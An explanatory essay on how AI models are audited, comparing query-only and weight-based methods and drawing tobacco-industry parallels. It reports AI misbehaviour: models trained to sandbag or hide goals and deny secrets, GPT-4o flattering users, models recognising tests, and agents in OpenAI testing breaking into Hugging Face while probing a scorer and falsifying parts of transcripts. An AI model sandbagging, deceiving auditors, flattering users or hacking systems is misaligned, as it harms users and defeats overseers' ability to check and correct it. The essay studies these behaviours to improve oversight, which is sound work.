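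A provider that wants to avoid notice can send only some requests, perhaps one in ten, to the cheaper model, and no single reply would reveal this. *API-TAIL* describes a statistical test that uses only the text of the replies and the weights of the model the provider claims to run.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. An auditor who has the weights can run the advertised model over a provider's reply and work out how surprising each token is. The surprise is the negative logarithm of the token's probability. Each reply then gets a score:

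z = (total surprise − expected total surprise) / standard deviation of the total

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the expected total for a reply is 60 and the standard deviation is 6. A reply that totals 63 has z = 0.5, which looks ordinary. A reply that totals 81 has z = 3.5, so another model may well have written it. If the z-scores of honest replies followed the normal curve, only about one in 740 would exceed 3, and a batch of 200 honest replies would usually contain no scores that high.

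A provider can honestly make its model's wording more random, which raises the surprise of every reply. The test therefore first finds the level of randomness that brings the batch's scores as close to zero overall as possible. This removes shifts that affect all the replies but keeps the unusual scores of individual replies. The auditor then counts the replies that still score above 3. The test flags the provider only if there are more than the advertised model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 plausible honest settings.

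The researchers tried the test on 26 services selling access to Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, two models with public weights. In the worst case, it falsely flagged a service in 6.9% of simulated audits. The researchers had judged these services honest from documentation and a short probe, so flagging a dishonest one would have counted as a false alarm. They also simulated providers that sent 10% of requests to a substitute. With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 US cents, the test caught the provider at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request style.

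The result depends heavily on the substitute, so the other three combinations matter. The table gives the chance of detection when a provider advertised Qwen3.8-27B, used its default settings and sent 10% of 200 requests to a substitute.

| Substitute | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from a different developer | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model with a different design | 100% |
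| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, hosted by another company | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, hosted by its developer | 0% |

The test caught the same substitute 69% of the time when one operator ran the model and never when another did. Doubling the number of requests raised the first rate to 93%, but the second stayed at 0%. A flag from this test is therefore fairly good evidence of substitution, but a pass does not rule out that the model is a close relative of the advertised one.

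The test also needs a reference copy of the model, as a genetic test for Brown & Williamson's Y-1 tobacco would have needed a sample of the plant. Customers can therefore use it on companies that host models with public weights, but not on a developer that keeps its weights private. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes checking such developers' services through the summaries of a model's reasoning that they show to users. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* discusses secure hardware that could prove which model had run, but providers would have to agree to install it. Without such hardware, a dishonest provider could try to recognise an auditor's queries and answer only those with the real model.

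### Casper and O'Neil on query-only audits

Confirming that a model is the one advertised doesn't show whether it is safe or fair. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that outside auditors cannot settle these questions by sending queries and reading answers. As far as was publicly known, outside auditors of the leading models had mostly been limited to this method.

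Cathy O'Neil, a professional algorithm auditor, had read an early version of the paper. In February 2024 she replied on her blog, mathbabe, with *Black box auditing is fine*, calling all five of the paper's criticisms of query-only audits wrong. For three of the five, though, she accepted the claim and denied only that it was a problem.

Casper and colleagues first argue that an AI system can receive so many different inputs that an auditor has to guess which ones matter, and the guesses tend to miss jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off). O'Neil answered that she doesn't guess, but uses all the historical data she can get, which shows how a system treated real people.

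Testing on typical inputs works well for a system that scores patients or loan applicants, since next year's applicants will probably resemble last year's. It works less well for a chatbot, whose users can type anything. Suppose an auditor tries 3,000 typical prompts and finds no failure. The failure rate on such prompts is then probably below 1 in 1,000, because a rate that high would have produced at least one failure about 95% of the time. A service that handles a million prompts a day could still fail nearly a thousand times. The auditor would also have learned almost nothing about a trigger that typical prompts do not contain. If the trigger were four particular words in order, from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10^16 possibilities, and trying a million every second would take more than 300 years.

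O'Neil's historical data also doesn't come from querying. Companies give it to her, or regulators demand it. Casper and colleagues would class records of how a company has used its system as outside-the-box access. O'Neil's audits rely on records that an ordinary customer cannot get, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

The paper also argues that an auditor who can only query a system cannot study its parts separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter that blocks the reply. O'Neil replied that an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, and that the people who fix the problem should find its source. For example, an audit can find that an algorithm treats Black patients badly without identifying which component is responsible. She is right about a service as the company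 sells it today. But a government deciding whether a developer can safely publish a model's weights would need to know how the model behaves without the filter, because anyone who downloaded the weights could leave the filter out.

Casper and colleagues also warn that query-only tests can mislead. The auditor's choice of inputs skews the results, and a system may pass simple tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the output for just those cases. O'Neil said that an auditor need not care about the reasoning as long as the system passes consistently, preferably on many tests.

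Whether consistent passing is enough depends on how closely the tests resemble real use. Barclay cigarettes consistently scored very low on the smoking machine, but people who smoked them drew in considerably more than the machine measured. O'Neil's method largely avoids this problem because it uses records of real patients, which is like measuring smokers directly. An auditor who writes the test prompts is more exposed to it, because the prompts, like the smoking machine, may not match real use.

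The paper cites evidence that explaining a model's decisions by changing the input and watching the output often misidentifies causes, and that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they reached them. O'Neil agreed, and added that explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should look for harm instead. That doesn't help people who are legally entitled to an explanation, as those harmed by an automated decision may be under European Union law.

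Later work suggests that careful querying can do better than either side expected. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in other models and then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a short program and misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. The names of the function's inputs had misled the model, and when the agent changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 replies. A complete investigation cost about one or two dollars.

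This is good causal evidence, and getting it did not require the model's weights. It shows which part of the prompt caused an error, but not what in the training made the model rely on names or whether the developer knew about this.

The paper's last criticism is that queries offer little help with repairs. An auditor can hand over a list of bad answers, and the developer can train the model not to give them, but the underlying fault may remain. O'Neil replied that an auditor who is also paid to fix problems has a conflict of interest. She seems right that auditors should not do the repairs, and the developer already has the weights needed to do them. But an auditor may still have to judge whether a repair worked, and repeating the prompts the developer has just trained on would be a poor test.

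O'Neil's argument is strongest on how a system affected people for whom records exist. Casper and colleagues have the better argument when the behaviour is rare or someone has hidden it.

### Experiments with planted behaviour

To measure how well auditors find hidden behaviour, researchers can train a model to have a secret aim or habit, then ask people or AI agents who don't know the secret to find it.

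Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential game of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to please the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams of human auditors found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One technique that worked was to examine the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, which splits the activity into separate features that a person can often name. Four teams are too few to show how much any one tool or kind of access contributed.

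Auditors did much worse in a game about sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, split into two teams of three or four people. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. The other team had 160 person-hours to identify those two, and could use prompts, transcripts and some measurements of the models' internal activity.

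The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the sandbaggers and accused all three harmless models, largely because the other team had given those models odd, suspicious-looking habits. The habits also triggered some of the internal measurements, although the measurements did correctly point to one sandbagger. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the auditors classified two correctly, slightly worse than the average result of tossing a coin for each model. In an earlier trial with simpler models, querying had mostly worked. The difference suggests that the result depends a good deal on how hard somebody has tried to fool the auditor.

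Training on one correct example of the test task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. But this training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) also uses training to bring out a hidden behaviour when the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. The auditor still needs examples of the kind of behaviour to look for, and the method's error rates are unknown.

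Other experiments compared questioning models directly with using tools that read their internals. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and a third gave advice that assumed the user's gender.

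The most effective methods needed no access to the model's internals. In one, called prefilling, the tester writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as the start of an admission, and lets the model finish the sentence. In another, the model writes the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep the secret may not apply. Both let an AI auditor identify the instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time. Tools that read the internals also helped, but less. No method worked well when the tester asked directly about the secret word.

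### A larger comparison

Sheshadri and colleagues tested more tools on more models. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess it, which made 56 models. An AI investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right.

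| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and prefilled replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools, with success rates above 50%, use only the model's inputs and outputs. They did well only when a second AI model wrote a large variety of prompts for them. When the investigator used the same techniques unaided, it did no better than with ordinary chat. Adjusting the model's internal activity made results worse, because the adjusted models often reported faults they did not have and sent the investigator after false leads.

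Tools that use a model's internals helped with some models. In one version of a model with a hidden scepticism about AI regulation, the investigator found the scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. With two of the query-only tools, the investigator found it in 15.

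Another behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company. No tool that used the model's internals helped to find this one. When the model had to write the user's messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator followed up this clue. The investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

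These success rates are generous, since a real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to find out which one was true. The rates also fell when the models were better at keeping their secrets, from an average of 51.3% across all the tools on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The table's row for ordinary chat is the one that applies to members of the public. Prefilling a reply, or making a model continue plain text, requires more control over the input than a chat window gives. Researchers count these methods as black-box testing, but a company can withhold access to them from its customers, just as it withholds the model's weights.

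### When access to the internals helps

Querying may do well in these experiments because the models' own words reveal how they behave. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled for this with 720 small models. Each model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car, using a secret rule that depended on one to four of ten facts. The researchers trained some models to explain their rule honestly and some to explain it falsely, and gave the rest no training in explanation. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

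| Training in explanation | Accuracy from ten decisions alone | With the model's own explanation | With the best tool that reads the internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| Honest | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| False | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

When the models explained themselves honestly, asking them worked at least as well as any tool (81.8% against 79.4%, a gap small enough to be chance). When the explanations were false, using them made the auditor slightly less accurate than ignoring them. In that case, the best tool, which estimates how much each fact contributed to a decision, improved accuracy by nearly four percentage points. Other well-known tools, including sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable improvement.

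The gain was larger when the auditor had fewer decisions to examine. With only three, it was about ten points for the models that gave false explanations or had not been trained to explain. The tool was also better at identifying which facts a rule depended on than at predicting decisions. Access to the weights is therefore more useful to an auditor who wants to know which facts a decision depends on, and has reason to doubt the developer's or the model's account, than to one who only wants to predict what the model will do.

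These gains came from rules that the researchers had planted. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI agent read a conversation and had to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools made the agent's predictions better than reading the conversation alone, and the result was the same with agents from three companies. The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The tool whose output the researchers analysed most closely produced an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

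Planted behaviour may also be unusually easy to find in a model's internals. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same habits by seven training methods, which they adjusted so that the habits showed up about equally often in the models' replies. Some methods still made the habits much easier for tools to find in the internals than others did. The habits were often among the hardest to find when developers had mixed them into the model's original training, which is more realistic. Cywiński and colleagues had already met this problem in an early draft of their study, where tools that read the internals looked unrealistically good on the secret-word model because it had been trained on little except its secret.

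Auditors may still need a model's weights. An auditor who has them can also send queries, prefill replies and continue plain text as often as necessary, so in principle more access cannot make an audit worse. In practice it can, as the honesty experiment shows, if the extra tool produces misleading clues and the auditor follows them. The results come from tools of 2025 and 2026, tested on models that were mostly small or had narrow, deliberate secrets. Still, they show that Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access rests more on what auditors could do with it than on what current tools reliably achieve.

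### Behaviour that queries cannot reveal

Better prompts will not reveal every behaviour of a model. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant a behaviour that no feasible number of queries would uncover.

A model may also respond differently when a prompt looks like a test, as leading models did in research cited by Taylor and colleagues. A cigarette could not detect the smoking machine, but a test of an AI model can fail if some detail gives it away, even when it closely imitates ordinary use. Asking the model whether it noticed is not a reliable check, so Anthropic has used tools that read the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 to look for cases in which they recognised a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues point out that nobody has an independent way to check what the tools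 report in such cases.

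## What weights, training records and insiders add for AI models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can take the model apart, roughly as a chemist could take apart a cigarette. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own computers and record its internal activity while it answers. A downloaded copy stays the same, so a second laboratory can repeat a test exactly.

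Outsiders can also alter the model. They can switch off one part, ask the same question again, and see whether the behaviour disappears. If it does, that is good evidence that the part produces the behaviour.

A model's weights include no record of the texts the developer trained it on or of what the developer was trying to achieve, so finding a behaviour in the weights does not show how it got there. Experiments published in 2025 suggest that even an outsider with both the weights and the training data might not find the cause.

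### A preference passed on through lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one AI model could pass a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues at the University of Chicago repeated and extended those experiments.

The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love an animal such as cats. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and throw out any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train a second copy of the model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never receives the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats much more often than it did before this training.

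Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through a service OpenAI sells. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with public weights, they found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Nief and colleagues used models with public weights because OpenAI does not explain how its service trains a model. They trained each student on 10,000 lists and asked it 50 differently worded questions, 100 times each. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4%, with Qwen's default standing instructions in both training and testing.

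The result depended heavily on the training method. Both teams used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra numbers to add to them. A model's weights come in large grids. If W₀ is one of these grids, the trained version is

W = W₀ + (α / r) × B × A

B is a tall grid with r columns, A is a wide grid with r rows, and α is a constant that controls the size of the change. A higher r, called the rank, allows more complicated changes. For a 3,000 by 10,000 grid, full training adjusts 30 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 8 × (3,000 + 10,000), or 104,000.

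With the same default instructions, Qwen mentioned wolves in 1.0% of its answers at rank 2. The share peaked at 50.4% at rank 32 and fell to 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights directly. No rank produced a preference for dolphins, and Meta's Llama 3.1 did not show the effect for any animal they tried.

The instructions given before the conversation also affected the results. Qwen's default instructions begin by telling the model that it is Qwen. The researchers tried instructions that called it ChatGPT, and they ran the model without any instructions. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned wolves when the rank was 32.

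| Instructions during training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with none | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The two large figures come from students that were trained and tested with the same named instructions. The 19.9% probably doesn't indicate transfer, since the student trained with no instructions scored almost the same when tested as ChatGPT. An auditor who tested the first student without its usual instructions would have seen 12.9% and had little reason to look further.

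Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA and an unstable way to pass on a trait. Their results for Qwen support this conclusion, and make it unlikely that traits often spread between models this way by accident. Their explanation may not apply to the GPT models, because nobody outside OpenAI can check how its service trained them.

An investigator who obtained the 10,000 lists would find only numbers. Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to the places in the lists where the teacher and the student would predict different numbers, and the effect vanished when the training skipped them. But finding those places requires the teacher as well as the data. The most useful record would be a note that someone had told the teacher to love wolves. Tobacco chemists had a similar problem with reconstituted sheet, because a factory's records would show the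 source of the nicotine in the sheet better than any test.

Nief and colleagues switched on the LoRA additions only at the word "Qwen" in the standing instructions, and recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. When they switched the additions on everywhere except that word, very little of the effect remained. They knew that lists of numbers had caused the preference because they had made the lists. Someone who had only downloaded the student could have discovered that the word "Qwen" set off a liking for cats, but would have had no reason to suspect the lists.

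### Why GPT-4o began to flatter its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users could see this behaviour in their conversations, but they could not see what OpenAI had changed. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

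In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. It gave a much fuller explanation on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

In one stage of training, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals measure different things, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or liked by users, and some count more than others. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting flattery.

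The example below uses invented scores for two answers to a user who has shown the model a poor business plan.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| User feedback | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total if feedback counts for 40% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Total if feedback counts for 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Training favours the candid answer when user feedback counts for 40%, and the flattering one when it counts for 50%. The change in this example comes from a decision to give users' opinions a little more weight, without anyone deciding that the model should flatter people.

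Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the update gave good results, as did a trial with a small number of users. None of the tests it used to approve launches checked for flattery. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable results and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's account is honest. In it, the company admits that it overruled its testers, an embarrassing fact that no outsider could have discovered by using ChatGPT. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged flattery, and it withdrew the update within days, although the users in its trial had liked it. If OpenAI had wanted a flattering model, it would probably have kept the update longer.

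Still, the explanation comes from OpenAI, whose conduct is in question, and the company hedged it as an "early assessment" that the changes "may have played a part". The best way to check would be to repeat the training several times, leaving out one change each time, and measure how much each version flatters users. OpenAI did not report doing this, and outsiders can't do it without the reward signals and the earlier model.

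An unintended effect can still be foreseeable. OpenAI wrote that it had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It did intend to make answers that users liked. Under the test the FDA applied to cigarettes in 1996, a maker could be held to intend an effect that a reasonable manufacturer would foresee. An investigator using that test would want to know what OpenAI's staff had predicted about the new signal before they added it, which the published account does not cover.

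### What logs showed about motive at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the program that scored the test worked. An outsider who knew only about the break-in might reasonably have guessed that they were looking for the answers to the test instead.

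Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. These logs showed that agents had worked out how to produce the answers days before the attack. But in their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. METR understood that OpenAI had never built this check. The agents' mistaken assumption, which nobody at Hugging Face could have known about, explains why agents that already had the answers would look for information about the scorer.

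METR listed several weaknesses in the evidence. There was too much text to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. The data missed a small part of the activity. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained passages that the agents had falsified, though only on a small scale. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what produced its behaviour. The transcripts are still more useful than an explanation given afterwards, because they recorded the reasoning as the agents worked, and the messages between agents provide a second source.

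OpenAI also controlled much of the investigation. It set the dates that METR could examine, limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It admitted that it had made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders. However, it stood by its conclusions and wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where the report noted it.

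METR's work did not cover earlier incidents during training. Knowing what the agents were after does not explain why training had produced agents that behaved this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to study that question after serious incidents, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. This would require training records as well as logs, and METR acknowledged that a full investigation might take weeks or months.

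### What lawsuits have brought out

Most of the tobacco companies' papers became public because people sued the companies. People are now suing AI companies over chatbots. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI deliberately made GPT-4o flattering to keep users engaged, which the company says it never intended. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes a similar claim and cites OpenAI's public admission about how GPT-4o's answers had skewed.

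Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety. The states treat the models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. They also cite whistleblowers and other insiders who say the company should know about the dangers and tests too little before each release.

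These are accusations in a complaint, which gives only one side's case. The insiders' statements, at least as Bernard and Hendrix summarise them, are about the company's haste and knowledge of risk. None describes anyone choosing flattery to keep people using ChatGPT, whereas Farone and Uydess described Philip Morris choosing nicotine levels. OpenAI's post is more specific about GPT-4o than any of these statements, and it supports the plaintiffs' account of what the model did but not their explanation of why.

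Much of the material courts have dealt with so far consists of conversations. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports on lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, because it judged that the messages did not show an imminent and credible risk. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of the conversations into the public record by 8 December, over OpenAI's objections. She allowed the parties to black out only one name and any practical instructions for making weapons.

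Other conversations have reached the courts but not the public. In the Raine case, OpenAI filed the transcripts of a user, Adam Raine, under seal and said that his family's complaint had quoted selected portions that needed more context. News publishers suing over copyright won access to 20 million anonymised logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

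Logs like these are better evidence of behaviour than test prompts, because they record the model's replies to real people. They resemble the historical data that O'Neil uses in her audits. But a log cannot show why the model gave those replies, just as a smoker's blood sample cannot show why a factory used ammonia.

The copyright case has also produced internal messages. *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’* (Katz, 2026) describes papers that became public on 17 September. *OpenAI, Microsoft executives’ quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense* (Arab News) reports that Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, had called OpenAI's products "largely substitutive" for publishers' work and said they would become more so. This matters because OpenAI and its investor Microsoft argue that their products do not replace journalism. However, the publishers chose the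 quotations, and the court had not yet ruled on the argument.

In one of the quotations, Brent Hecht, a Microsoft scientist, said that millions of people would see AI companies' use of their work as theft. Microsoft replied that this was one employee's view, not the company's. Philip Morris had said much the same about its draft paper on Table. The reply is more convincing for Hecht than it would be for Turley, who was in charge of the product he was describing.

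In the same case, the publishers accuse OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs and of hiding, for two years, tools that could search its training data for their articles, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. If they are right, OpenAI could have checked whether the articles were in its training data while the publishers had to guess.

The closest equivalent to the tobacco papers comes from a different company, Meta. In January 2026 New Mexico released internal messages about AI companions, which are chatbots that play a character. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* reports that Mark Zuckerberg approved access for minors although safety staff had warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls and that managers had refused,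 citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* adds that he did not want the chatbots to have explicit conversations with minors. Meta accused the state of "cherry picking".

The messages are good evidence that staff raised the risk and that somebody senior decided against the controls. They are weaker evidence of Zuckerberg's reasons, because the employee was reporting what managers had said about his decision. They also concern who could use the chatbots rather than how the models were trained. To show purpose in training, a document would have to explain something like why the developer chose a particular reward signal, and the court releases reported by early December 2026 do not seem to include such a document for GPT-4o.

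### Who can demand records without suing

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, including American companies. They must publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also keep technical documentation that covers the training method, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise. Companies must give this documentation to regulators on request but do not have to publish it.

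Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The documentation reveals more about purpose than a list of ingredients does, because it has to include reasons. But the developer writes those reasons, as cigarette makers do under the EU's tobacco directive. A company could truthfully describe a thumbs-up signal as a way to make answers more helpful without disclosing what else its staff expected the signal to do.

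California's AB 2013 is also binding. Since 1 January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI available in the state to post a high-level summary of their training data. Hattingh notes in a commentary on the law that Anthropic and OpenAI have already published theirs. An artist checking whether a company trained on a particular drawing may learn where a dataset came from and when the company collected it, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A summary could also accurately describe Cloud and colleagues' student data as "lists of three-digit numbers" without revealing that training on those numbers can pass on a preference for cats.

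Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued to block the law at the end of December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company says the law destroys its property by forcing disclosure, is too vague, and unconstitutionally compels it to speak.

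xAI's property argument resembles the one that defeated Massachusetts's rule on cigarette additives, but it is harder to make because a high-level summary reveals much less than a ranked list of each brand's ingredients. A summary vague enough to protect every secret, though, may be of little use to anyone investigating a model.

In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI data disclosure law (Claims Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). He decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not whether the law is constitutional (Jones Walker, *When Courts Become the Regulator*). xAI appealed, and the appeal judges seemed sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026). They had not published a decision by 28 November.

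The argument about compelled speech could affect more than training data laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the outcome depends on how strictly the judges examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few disclosure rules would survive. Bernal applied an intermediate standard, and California wants the most lenient one, which would give states the most room to require disclosure. A broad ruling for xAI could endanger California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law, SB 315. An auditor could in principle examine records that a public summary leaves out, but only if given access to them.

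Companies have also made promises that no law requires. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see far more than customers or readers of public summaries, possibly including the training records that METR's six-day visit did not cover. OpenAI set important terms of that visit, such as which dates METR could study, when it could come back and how much it could quote. A voluntary promise leaves such choices to the company.
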